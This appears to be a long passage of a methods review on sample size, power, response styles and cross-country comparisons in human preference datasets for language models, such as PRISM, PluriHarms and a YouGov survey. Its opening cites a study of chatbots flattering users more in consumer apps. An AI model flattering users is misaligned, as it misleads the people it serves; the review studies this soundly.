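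Klem and Peters (2026) give an example of careful practice in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, which tests whether four chatbots flatter users more through their consumer apps than through developer interfaces. They used a power analysis to set the sample size before collecting data, sorted their tests into families, and applied a Bonferroni correction within each. They tested the interaction directly to see whether the gap differed between chatbots, instead of comparing significant results with non-significant ones. They could collect 57,000 responses because chatbots are inexpensive to query. Human raters cost more, but planning a study with them this way takes no more work.

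### Exaggerated and reversed results

A study with low power can easily miss a real difference. Gelman and Carlin describe a second problem, which affects studies that do find a significant difference. When a sample is small, only an unusually large estimate can reach significance, so the significant estimates are mostly too large, and some have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect, and the Type S error rate as the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign.

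Suppose 55% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats prefer response A, and a study samples 30 people from each party. Of 10,000 simulated studies of this design, about 670 would give a significant result. The gap in each of those would be at least 25 points, because smaller gaps aren't significant with so few people. The average gap would be about 31 points, six times the true gap. In about 90 of the 670, Democrats would appear to prefer A more often than Republicans.

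The next table shows how this changes with the number of raters, using the normal approximation.

| Raters per party | Power | Average significant gap (true gap: 5 points) | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7% | 31 points | 14% |
| 100 | 11% | 17 points | 3.5% |
| 400 | 29% | 9 points | 0.1% |
| 1,560 | 80% | 5.6 points | Almost none |

Even a large sample can mislead when the true difference is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 paper that used a survey of 2,972 people and reported that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters than other parents were (56% against 48%). Other research suggests that such differences rarely exceed one or two percentage points. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from that survey would overstate its size eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of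 the time.

Lakens et al. (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that Type S and Type M errors are less useful for designing or interpreting studies than their popularity suggests. They prefer reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant, or correcting the estimate for selection. They also recommend testing against the smallest effect that matters instead of against zero. For a party comparison, this could mean testing whether the gap exceeds two points. The critical effect size is the easiest of these to add to a paper. If readers know that only gaps above 25 points could have been significant in a 30-person comparison, they can see that a reported gap of 31 is close to that minimum and may be exaggerated.

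### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas suit simple designs, but preference data usually have raters with uneven workloads, prompts that several people share, and scores that bunch near the top of the scale. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation for such cases. The analyst chooses a statistical test, a sample size and an assumed true effect, then writes a program that generates thousands of artificial datasets with that size and effect and runs the test on each. Power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. In their opening example, where 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another, a sample of 100 people has more than 80% power and a sample of 25 has about 30%.

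Simulated data must vary in the ways real data do; treating all raters as identical, for example, would overstate the power. To simulate people rating two models, Card and colleagues need seven quantities: the baseline score, the difference between the models, how much raters vary in general and in their reaction to each model, how much items vary in the same two ways, and the leftover noise. For a comparison of groups, the important addition is how much the gap between the groups varies from prompt to prompt.

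Card and colleagues estimated these quantities from several large datasets and applied them to typical designs. Among 117 comparisons of models in papers from a 2019 language-processing conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common choice. Under the conditions in most of the datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items lacked adequate power unless the two models differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. By the argument above, a difference between groups of raters would have been even harder to detect than a difference between models.

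The effect size assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the study. Some researchers instead compute power from the difference they observed, as if it were the true one. Card and colleagues explain that this only restates the *p*-value. A difference with a *p*-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, whether the study had 40 raters or 40,000. Every non-significant result looks underpowered by this method, even if the study was large enough to rule out any difference that matters. Gelman and Carlin add that when a result is significant, the observed effect is probably exaggerated, and so is the power computed from it. They do support calculating power after a study if the effect size comes from earlier research.

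Nobody seems to have set the size of the main preference datasets by calculating how many people it would take to detect a particular group difference. PRISM's American and British samples have at least 300 people each because that was Prolific's minimum for a representative sample, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that letting raters choose their own topics "limits statistical power". This design was reasonable for a dataset with many purposes.

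### A study that could detect a five-point party difference

Suppose researchers want to know whether Republicans and Democrats differ by five percentage points in how often they prefer an answer that takes a position over one that lays out both sides. They write 100 prompts with two fixed responses each, and every rater judges 20 prompts drawn at random. With *n* raters per party making *m* choices each across *K* prompts, the variance of the estimated gap is about

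$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times [1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}]}{nm} + \frac{\tau^2}{K}$$

The first term is the variance from sampling raters, including the design effect. The second term uses τ, the standard deviation of the party gap across prompts. Detecting a true gap of five points with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 5/2.8, or 1.79 points.

Neither the ICC nor τ is known in advance. The calculation assumes an ICC of 0.10, which is more cautious than the 0.03 from PRISM-X, and a τ of 10 points, as in the earlier north–south example.

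| Design | Raters per party |
|---|---|
| One choice each between one pair of responses | 1,560 |
| 20 choices each from 100 prompts | 330 |
| The same, with weights that raise the variance from raters by 30% | 430 |
| The same, testing three qualities of the answers instead of one | 680 |
| The same, allowing for 10% of raters to fail quality checks | 750 |

The study needs about 1,500 partisans and 30,000 choices. With that sample, an estimated gap near zero could rule out differences of more than about four points in either direction, so a null result would also be worth publishing.

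The number of prompts matters as much as the number of people. With only 30 prompts, the choice of prompts alone would give a standard error of 1.83 points, so no number of raters could bring the total standard error under 1.79. The assumption about τ is the weakest part of the plan. If τ were 15 points instead of 10, the plan would need nearly 7,000 raters per party instead of 680, but writing 200 prompts instead of 100 would reduce that to about 750. A pilot study with a few dozen prompts, followed by a simulation of the full design, would be a cheap way to find out which case applies.

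An academic team could afford a study of this size. Kirk and colleagues put the cost of recruiting PRISM's 1,500 participants at about £15,000.

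## Whether different groups are answering the same question

With 1,500 partisans, researchers could detect a five-point gap between Republicans and Democrats, but they could not tell from the sample size what caused it. Two groups with the same preferences can give different ratings because one rates more generously or because the groups asked about different things. Groups with different preferences can also look alike if their answers are unstable or if none of the responses shown suits either group. A larger sample helps only with unstable answers, and it makes artificial gaps more misleading because even small ones become statistically significant.

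### How people use a rating scale

In survey research, a response style is a habit that affects someone's answers whatever the question. Two examples are acquiescence, which is agreeing with statements regardless of what they say, and extreme responding, which is choosing answers near the ends of a scale. Both matter for datasets that collect scores. PRISM's raters, for example, moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without being told how good a reply had to be to deserve a given score. The interface recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

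A simple model separates these habits from opinions:

$$\text{rating} = 50 + a_g + b_g \times (\text{opinion} - 50) + \text{error}$$

Here *a* is a group's general generosity, and *b* is how far the group spreads its answers around the midpoint. Suppose northerners and southerners both think that response A deserves 80 and response B deserves 60. Northerners use the scale literally (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), but southerners favour the ends (*a* = 0, *b* = 1.25), so their ratings are 87.5 and 62.5. An analyst would conclude that southerners like the responses five points more on average and prefer A by 25 points instead of 20, even though the two groups have the same opinion of both responses.

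Measurement invariance is the condition that a rating means the same thing in every group. In this model, it holds when *a* and *b* are the same for all groups. If only *b* is the same, an analyst can compare how strongly each group prefers A to B, but not the groups' average ratings. The usual tests of invariance compare patterns of answers to several questions about the same quality, but most preference datasets ask for only one overall judgment.

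Response styles vary between countries. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared how secondary-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used rating scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the Canadian and American students, and the Americans chose the extremes most often. In 2006 Anne-Wil Harzing reported large differences across 26 countries in how much people tended to agree with statements regardless of content and to choose extreme answers. She also found that people gave more extreme answers in their native language and more middle answers in English.

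Harzing's finding about language is a concern for PRISM, whose raters worked almost entirely in English. Presumably most of the Americans and Britons were using their first language, while most of the Mexicans and Chileans were not. Mexicans could therefore look more moderate than Americans for reasons unrelated to AI. Even a small effect could matter. PRISM can detect a gap of just under three points between Americans and Britons, so it would also detect a three-point gap in how generously people score.

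### What forced choices, vignettes and translation checks repair

Asking raters to choose between two responses removes the effect of generosity and most of the effect of extreme responding, since someone who exaggerates the distance between 80 and 60 still puts 80 first. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are, but an analyst can turn PRISM's scores into rankings, though this loses how strongly each person felt. Some people still tend to pick whichever response comes first, so researchers need to shuffle the order. If the interface allows ties, one age group may also call two responses equal more readily than another.

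A forced choice also cannot ensure that raters apply the same standard. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Asking them twice would not expose the problem, because each would answer consistently. Detecting it requires other methods, such as interviews or an analysis of differential item functioning, which matches people from two groups who answer alike overall and then looks for questions on which they still differ. This analysis can flag a few odd questions, but not a misunderstanding that affects every question equally.

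Ghafouri and colleagues treat such disagreement as a flaw in the measuring instrument. That seems right if a paper claims that two groups applied the same standard of helpfulness and reached different verdicts, but it seems wrong if a developer only wants to know which response people prefer. Someone who looks for emotional support has expressed a real preference. Community Alignment's instructions fit the developer's question better because they told raters to rely only on their own opinions and personal preferences.

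Researchers can keep the scores and correct them using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Every respondent rates the same vignettes as well as their own situation, and the researcher interprets each self-rating relative to that person's vignette ratings. In a 2004 study by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, Chinese respondents reported having more say in their government than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignettes, because the Chinese respondents had applied a lower standard of what counts as having a say.

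A preference dataset could use a few fixed responses in the same way, such as a correct answer to a factual question and an obvious failure. A response about abortion would not work, because groups may disagree about it and the correction would then erase a real difference.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as the example of 100. These examples give everyone the same end points, but raters can still differ in how they space out the prompts in between.

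Studies in several languages also need translation checks. Professional translators prepared the material for the YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues, and the team left out prompts that would make little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The team also asked GPT-4o which of two responses was more secular, which provides an indirect check on the translations. GPT-4o agreed with the team's labels 80% of the time in English, Portuguese and Hindi, and 84% in French and Italian, so the intended contrast seems to have survived translation. This check cannot show whether a phrase sounds colder or more formal in Hindi than in English. Randomly assigning bilingual people to a language would be a better test. Indian participants took the survey in the language they preferred, so comparing the two language groups would mix the effect of language with differences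 between the people in each group.

The labels on a scale can matter as much as the translation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used language models to simulate respondents to a survey of 30 countries. On some questions with reversed scales, the simulation ranked countries backwards when the scale showed only numbers. Labelling the end points in words stopped this. Language models may make this mistake far more often than people do, but Wang cites research in which a minority of people answered reversed questions as though the direction had not changed.

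### Raters who contradict themselves

A response style pushes a person's answers the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters, who gave very different scores to nearly identical texts. They converted the texts into numerical vectors and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction (cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts). They flagged any pair of similar texts that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart, about one standard deviation of the score changes within raters.

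| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half (56.4%) of the similar prompts they rated, but the numbers don't support this. In an earlier draft, only 26.6% of the PRISM raters had any inconsistent pair, so the median rater's rate would be zero. The 56.4% appears to come from a much larger pool in the paper's robustness checks, where 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent. Requiring a similarity of 1 still left 26,582 pairs. PRISM contains only 27,172 prompts, and people rarely send the same prompt twice, so most of these pairs are probably different models' answers to a single prompt. Raters were supposed to give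 different answers different scores, so such pairs don't show inconsistency.

The 136 pairs have a milder version of the same problem, since only 65 of them involved identical responses. In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were all the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. These 44 cases are the clearest contradictions in the study, but some may not be changes of mind over time, because after the opening turn PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side, and short replies could be identical. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cannot show how often people contradict themselves.

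The PluriHarms figures come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 flagged cases, the rater scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The three pairs with equivalent content are a better test, and on those, 29% of raters' scores moved by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

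Even this test depends on one researcher's view of which prompts were equivalent. In a pair about reverse-engineering an app, only one prompt includes a reassurance, "without exploiting them". Elsewhere in the study, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score.

### What happened when the researchers filtered raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They first used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm. For each rater, they then divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. This result doesn't use the 15-point rule.

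They then simulated a small labelling project by drawing five raters at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results. If so, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of the labels.

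Keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the labels but did not necessarily improve them. That half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the filter left a stricter group than the original. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent raters bias labels towards permissiveness, but the way consistency is measured may create part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who gives 95 to almost every prompt about self-harm counts as consistent because their ratings vary little within that theme, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones may count as inconsistent.

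A filter like this can shrink a true difference between groups, because if one group really is more permissive, the filter removes more of its members. In PluriHarms, demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, which is mildly reassuring. But the analysis had only 97 raters, and a comparison between two halves of them could reliably detect only a difference with a *d* of about 0.57 or larger.

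### How unstable answers shrink a difference

Unstable answers matter even when they are equally common in both groups, because they make a true difference look smaller. Reliability is the share of the variance in raters' scores that comes from lasting differences between them, with the remainder coming from random fluctuation. Random fluctuation leaves the gap between two groups' average ratings unchanged, but it widens the spread between raters, which lowers *d*. The result is the attenuation formula:

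$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

With a true *d* of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.5, the observed *d* is about 0.28. Detecting a *d* of 0.4 takes about 98 raters per group, while detecting 0.28 takes 196. Halving the reliability always doubles the number of raters needed.

Collecting more answers from each rater raises reliability. With *m* answers per rater, the reliability of a rater's average is

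$$\frac{m \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}}.$$

For PRISM's 19 choices per rater and the ICC of 0.03 from PRISM-X, this gives a reliability of 0.37, whose square root is 0.61. The smallest *d* that PRISM can detect between Americans and Britons, 0.22, therefore corresponds to a true *d* of about 0.36. PRISM's slider scores are much more reliable, at about 0.93. But some raters are consistently more generous than others, so part of that reliability may come from response style rather than preference.

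With forced choices, random answers shrink the measured gap between groups. If 20% of the choices in both groups are random, a 10-point gap becomes 8 points.

### When changing an answer is reasonable

Some inconsistency is a sensible response to context. PRISM's raters saw up to four opening replies together, so they might reasonably score a plain greeting lower beside a livelier one. People can also hold several relevant views at once. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer is both balanced and evasive, so someone who values balance but dislikes evasion could defend either score. Ghafouri and colleagues call such judgments "constructed preferences", which people assemble from whatever comes to mind at the time.

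This kind of variation biases a group comparison only when the groups rate in different circumstances. For example, if one country's raters did the task just after an election and another's did not, political considerations would come to mind more easily for the first group, and the averages could differ even if the two populations usually agree.

Repeating some items would show how consistently each rater answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Researchers could then estimate reliability separately for each group to check whether one group's answers are noisier than another's.

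### When raters choose their own topics

When raters write their own prompts, as they did in PRISM, two groups can appear to prefer different models even if they would score the same answers identically. Suppose everyone would give model A 60 for its answers about politics and 70 for its recipes, and would give model B 50 for politics and 80 for recipes. If one group asks about politics 60% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and all their other prompts ask for recipes, the first group will rate A higher on average (64 to 62) and the second will rate B higher (74 to 68).

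| | Average for model A | Average for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 60% political prompts | 64 | 62 |
| Group with 20% political prompts | 68 | 74 |

The groups rank the models in opposite orders, although anyone from either group would give the same answer the same score.

Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by asking each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. When they compared models, they used only the opening prompts of 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type. This balance mattered because the model zephyr-7b ranked high in controversial conversations but not in those on any subject, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

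Balancing the types does not balance the topics within them, because people in different countries find different things controversial. An analyst could also weight the 22 topics equally in every group. But the topic labels cover only 70% of the opening prompts, and two people who both ask about religion may ask very different questions.

Kirk and colleagues also grouped nearly identical prompts, and 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious people all asked whether God exists. Their ratings still differed, which is good evidence that individuals disagree even about the same question. It is weak evidence about religious and irreligious people in general, because comparing seven people with seven can reliably detect only a *d* of about 1.5 or more. The raters also saw answers from different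 models, chosen at random from the 21 in PRISM.

Fixed prompts, like those in PluriHarms and the YouGov survey, remove the confound. But as Zhang and colleagues point out about their survey, people may apply different criteria to someone else's question than to their own.

Community Alignment combines both approaches. Its raters began with prompts that the researchers supplied, then wrote their own. However, the researchers told the model that drafted the supplied prompts to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. The supplied prompts, which are the part of the dataset best suited to comparing groups, therefore leave out many of the subjects on which groups seem most likely to disagree. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but other people would rarely have judged the same prompts.

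Comparisons between countries in Community Alignment also require checking whether participants saw the same responses in each language. Professionals translated the supplied prompts, but a language model generated the responses. If it generated them separately in each language, Brazilians and Italians may have seen different responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, so the values expressed in the responses can change with the language.

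### When all the responses are alike

Even when groups see identical prompts, differences between them cannot show if every response expresses the same values. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two value dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which give them less weight. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, diversity and political participation.

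Twenty-one models answered everyday prompts 20 times each, at a setting that makes the wording vary. GPT-4o then compared each answer with a balanced one to see which way it leaned. In sets of four answers, 15% had at least one that leaned toward traditional values, and 30% had at least one that leaned toward survival values. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably increase the variety of values, because an answer's wording can change without its values changing.

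If every answer had the same independent chance of leaning traditional, that chance would have to be about 4% for 15% of sets to contain at least one such answer. A rater would then have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one.

Missing options make group differences much harder to detect. Suppose 60% of one population and 40% of another would choose a traditional response whenever they saw one. If 15% of response sets include one, the two groups choose it 9% and 6% of the time overall. If 60% of response sets include one, they choose it 36% and 24% of the time. With one choice per person, detecting the first gap takes about 1,200 raters per group, and detecting the second takes about 225.

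To try to fix this, the researchers asked one model for four responses at once and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. Community Alignment used this method for three of the four responses in each opening turn and for all four in later turns.

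Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn preferences from the different kinds of sets. They took PRISM's opening prompts and had GPT-4o act as a rater who always picked the response closest to one value. They then trained Llama models on those choices and used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model expressed the value more than the original did. The table shows results for the smaller Llama model after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A win rate of 50% means no change.

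| Target value | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's original responses from 21 models | Deliberately different responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Deliberately different responses helped in nearly every test, but by varying amounts. For secular-rational values, win rates ranged from 54% to 70% across all the training methods. In one case, where the researchers showed examples of survival values to the smaller model instead of training it, the new responses did worse than PRISM's originals (43% against 49%).

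This experiment used no human preferences, and GPT-4o's judgments were imperfect. But the simulated rater focused far more narrowly on tradition than any real person would, and its preference was still barely detectable with PRISM's original responses. If religious and secular raters make similar choices in PRISM, it may be because they rarely had a traditional response to choose.

### Whether choosing the values in advance builds in the result

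One objection to this remedy is that researchers who put a traditional and a secular answer into every set will inevitably find that people differ over tradition. Zhang and colleagues first tested four dimensions from earlier research in an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants could describe a better answer if none of the options suited them, and they wrote their own ideal answers to four more prompts. Preferences varied most on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, so the researchers used those for 70% of the response sets in the main survey. But choosing dimensions because people varied on them made the main survey more likely to find variation too.

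Some variation between individuals also arises by chance. Suppose a traditional choice scores 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1. Someone who picks at random on three prompts has a 74% chance of averaging above or below 0.5, and so of appearing to lean one way. A wide spread of scores is therefore weak evidence that people hold different values.

The objection is much weaker for differences between groups. Everyone chooses from the same sets, so random choices would give both groups the same average, however far apart the options are. The survey of 15,000 people supports this, because these dimensions separated individuals within each country but not the countries themselves. If the design had created national differences, they would have appeared here, since Inglehart and Welzel found that the same dimensions separate countries in ordinary survey answers.

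The choice of dimensions affects which differences a study can find and how large they look. The same groups will usually differ more when they choose among sharply contrasting answers than when they use an ordinary chatbot. If two populations differ mainly in how blunt or how long they like an answer to be, a dataset built around tradition and security may miss the difference or, worse, mislabel it. For example, if the traditional answers are also longer, a group that likes short answers will look secular.

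Community Alignment can help analysts check whether groups are answering the same question, because raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. One rater preferred a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. If two groups chose differently, an analyst can read these explanations to see whether the raters were responding to an answer's values or its style.

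## Claims of differences between countries and cultures

The clearest difference between countries in these datasets is how often people chose a language model's default response. In the YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues, Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That gap is far too large to be sampling error, though its cause is uncertain. Most other claims about national or cultural differences rest on smaller groups, on raters who chose their own questions, or on judgments of something other than AI responses.

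### Topics and model rankings in PRISM

PRISM's raters talked about different topics, but it is hard to tell how much of this had to do with their countries. Kirk and colleagues fitted one regression for each of the 22 topics to predict whether a conversation opened on that topic, and clustered the standard errors by rater. The predictors were the rater's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, plus the type of conversation.

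The share of identity coefficients that are significant (11%, against 1% expected by chance) pools all five characteristics. It could be just as high if most of the significant coefficients were for age and religion and very few were for region. The tests are also not independent, because each prompt can belong to only one topic.

The best regional result is that raters from every other region brought up abortion less often than Americans did. Timing may explain part of this difference, since the raters wrote their prompts between 22 November and 22 December 2023, about a year and a half after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The war in Gaza had also begun only weeks earlier, and the Israel–Palestine conflict is another of the 22 topics. Regional differences in topics may therefore reflect the news of late 2023 as much as any lasting difference between cultures.

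The regional rankings are much weaker evidence. Whether the seven-place moves by a Llama model in Asia and a Mistral model in Africa reflect real differences depends on how far a model would move by chance. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people, with up to four models in each opening turn. Each rater therefore gave each of the 21 models about one score on average, so the Asian group, with at most 60 people, gave about 60 scores per model. In the PRISM-X follow-up, a rater's scores varied by about 22 points around their own average. A model's average among Asian raters would therefore have a standard error of about 3 points.

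If neighbouring models in the true ranking are one point apart, an error of 3 points moves a model about three places, and the largest of 21 such moves will typically be about seven places. So we would expect a fall of roughly seven places somewhere in the list even if Asian raters had the same tastes as everyone else.

The African group is about twice as large, and by the same calculation the largest move expected from chance is about five places. That makes the Mistral result slightly more interesting. But if the models are less than one point apart, chance would move them further, as the noise in Kirk and colleagues' random samples of 100 people suggests. Also, three-quarters of the African group were born in South Africa.

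Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. This result probably deserves more weight than the larger shifts because it draws on more than 300 American raters. But the Americans asked about different things from everyone else, so the drop may reflect how PaLM 2 handles American topics. To test the larger shifts, an analyst could draw random groups of 60 raters from all of PRISM and count how often some model moves seven places or more.

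### Five countries choosing from the same responses

The YouGov survey avoids the problem of topics because everyone chose from the same sets of responses. It had 3,000 people in each country, and each person answered 20 of the 60 prompts, so each prompt has about 1,000 answers per country. That is enough to detect a gap of about six percentage points between two countries in how often people choose a given response. Testing every prompt for all ten pairs of countries would take 600 tests, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the smallest reliably detectable gap to about 11 points.

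The main finding about values is that the countries look alike. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the distributions were very similar in all five countries. They suggest that the prompts explain this. Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, while the survey's prompts included "Who were the Normans?" and a request for advice on electronics for a five-year-old niece. The result is good evidence that national differences in values matter little for everyday requests like these, but it doesn't show whether Indians and Americans would choose similar responses about abortion. Small differences may also remain, because Zhang and colleagues plotted the distributions but didn't estimate the gaps between averages.

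The similarity depends on how the main analysis handled the default response, which appeared beside the three curated ones. The default usually leaned towards self-expression, so people often had two self-expression answers and only one survival answer. To keep the options balanced, the analysis excluded every case where someone chose the default. This is reasonable, but it removed 61% of American choices and only 35% of Indian ones.

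Because the main analysis leaves out the default response, two countries can look identical in it even if their people picked different answers. Suppose people who passed over the default spread their choices evenly over the other three responses. Americans and Indians would then both average exactly 0.5 on a scale from survival (0) to self-expression (1). If the default were counted as a self-expression answer, the averages would be about 0.81 for Americans and 0.68 for Indians.

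The next table shows how often people in each country chose the default. Someone who answers at random picks it 25% of the time, so careless answering pulls a country's rate down towards 25%. The last column shows how many of a country's answers would have to be random to produce its whole gap with the United States, assuming that its people otherwise share American tastes and that no American answered at random.

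| Country | Chose the default | Random answers needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | – |
| Italy | 53% | 22% |
| France | 51% | 28% |
| Brazil | 45% | 44% |
| India | 35% | 72% |

Carelessness could explain much of the Italian and French gaps, but it is very unlikely that 72% of Indian answers were random. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation either. The 26-point difference between Americans and Indians would have a margin of error of about six points even if the ICC were 0.10 and the gap varied by 20 points from prompt to prompt.

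So this difference remains, but the reason for it is less clear. Americans may like an answer that doesn't push a point of view, or they may like the values the default tends to express. Translation could also play a part, since only the Americans and half of the Indians read the original English. Comparing Indians who read English with Indians who read Hindi would be a first check, although the two groups differ in other ways too.

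Even this difference is modest compared with the variation within each country. Americans chose something other than the default more than a third of the time, and Indians chose the default more than a third of the time. Country accounts for about 3% of the variance in whether a choice went to the default.

The spread of value scores within countries is partly noise, because each score is based on few choices. Participants saw about 14 prompts on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. Excluding choices of the default response left the average American with fewer than three choices per dimension and the average Indian with between four and five. If people had picked at random among the other three responses, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.25 in the United States and 0.19 in India, so the American scores are noisier.

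Recruitment also limits the claim, because everyone in the samples had signed up to take YouGov's surveys. Half of the Indian participants preferred to read the survey in English, but only about one Indian in ten reported speaking English in the 2011 census. The 35% therefore comes from a group of Indians with unusually good English, and the figure for the rest of the country could be closer to the American one or further from it.

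The raters in Community Alignment were selected even more strongly for English. The vendor required all of them to know some English, including those who rated responses in French or Hindi, because they had to read instructions and explain their choices in English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English.

### Half a million comparisons from 2,000 people

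PLURAL covers 20 countries, four times as many as Community Alignment, and has about twice as many comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues created these comparisons by having a language model write five scenarios from each group of related survey answers, keeping the respondent's position the same in all five. The extra scenarios give a model more varied text to learn from, but no new information about what the respondent thinks. The sample size is therefore 2,000 respondents, and comparing two countries means comparing 100 people from each.

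With 100 people per country, two countries would have to differ by about 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question for the difference to be reliably detectable. The Integrated Values Survey, from which the respondents come, typically has at least 1,200 people per country and can detect a gap of about six points. The original survey is therefore a better source for comparing, for example, Japanese and Brazilian values. Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 people because simulated samples of that size closely matched each country's mix of sex, age and education, but a sample can match on these characteristics and still be too small to measure a difference precisely.

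The country-prediction test used 500 of these respondents, from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. For the synthetic data, the researchers turned the responses into numerical vectors, subtracted the rejected response from the preferred one, and averaged the results for each person. Accuracy fell from 89.4% with the survey answers to 78.0% with the synthetic data, so the conversion kept most of the information about nationality but doubled the number of mistakes, from about 53 to 110.

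High accuracy does not require a large difference on any one question, because a classifier can add up many small ones. Suppose two countries differ by a *d* of 0.3 on each of 41 unrelated questions. Combined, the questions separate the countries by

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{41} \approx 1.9$$

standard deviations, and the best possible classifier would be right about 83% of the time. Real survey questions overlap, so the gain from combining them is smaller, but the principle is the same. A developer deciding how a chatbot should answer one kind of question needs the difference on that question.

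The language models may also have added national differences that were not in the survey answers. They received each respondent's demographic profile, and many scenarios include local detail, such as a village in Matabeleland North. Subtracting one response from the other cancels detail that appears in both, but it would not cancel a stereotype that shaped only the preferred response. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers, which reduces this concern.

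They also trained a separate version of Llama on each of several countries' data and asked people there to compare it with the original. Thirty-one Indians, 40 Brazilians and 33 Japanese each judged answers to ten prompts from a pool of 36, which the researchers had picked because automated scores for the two models differed most on them. The estimated chance that an evaluator found the country-specific model's answer more typical of national values was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Indian and Japanese figures were significantly above half, but the Brazilian one was not. With 40 evaluators and an ICC of 0.10, the study could reliably detect only a lead of about ten points or more over an even split, so the Brazilian result is inconclusive.

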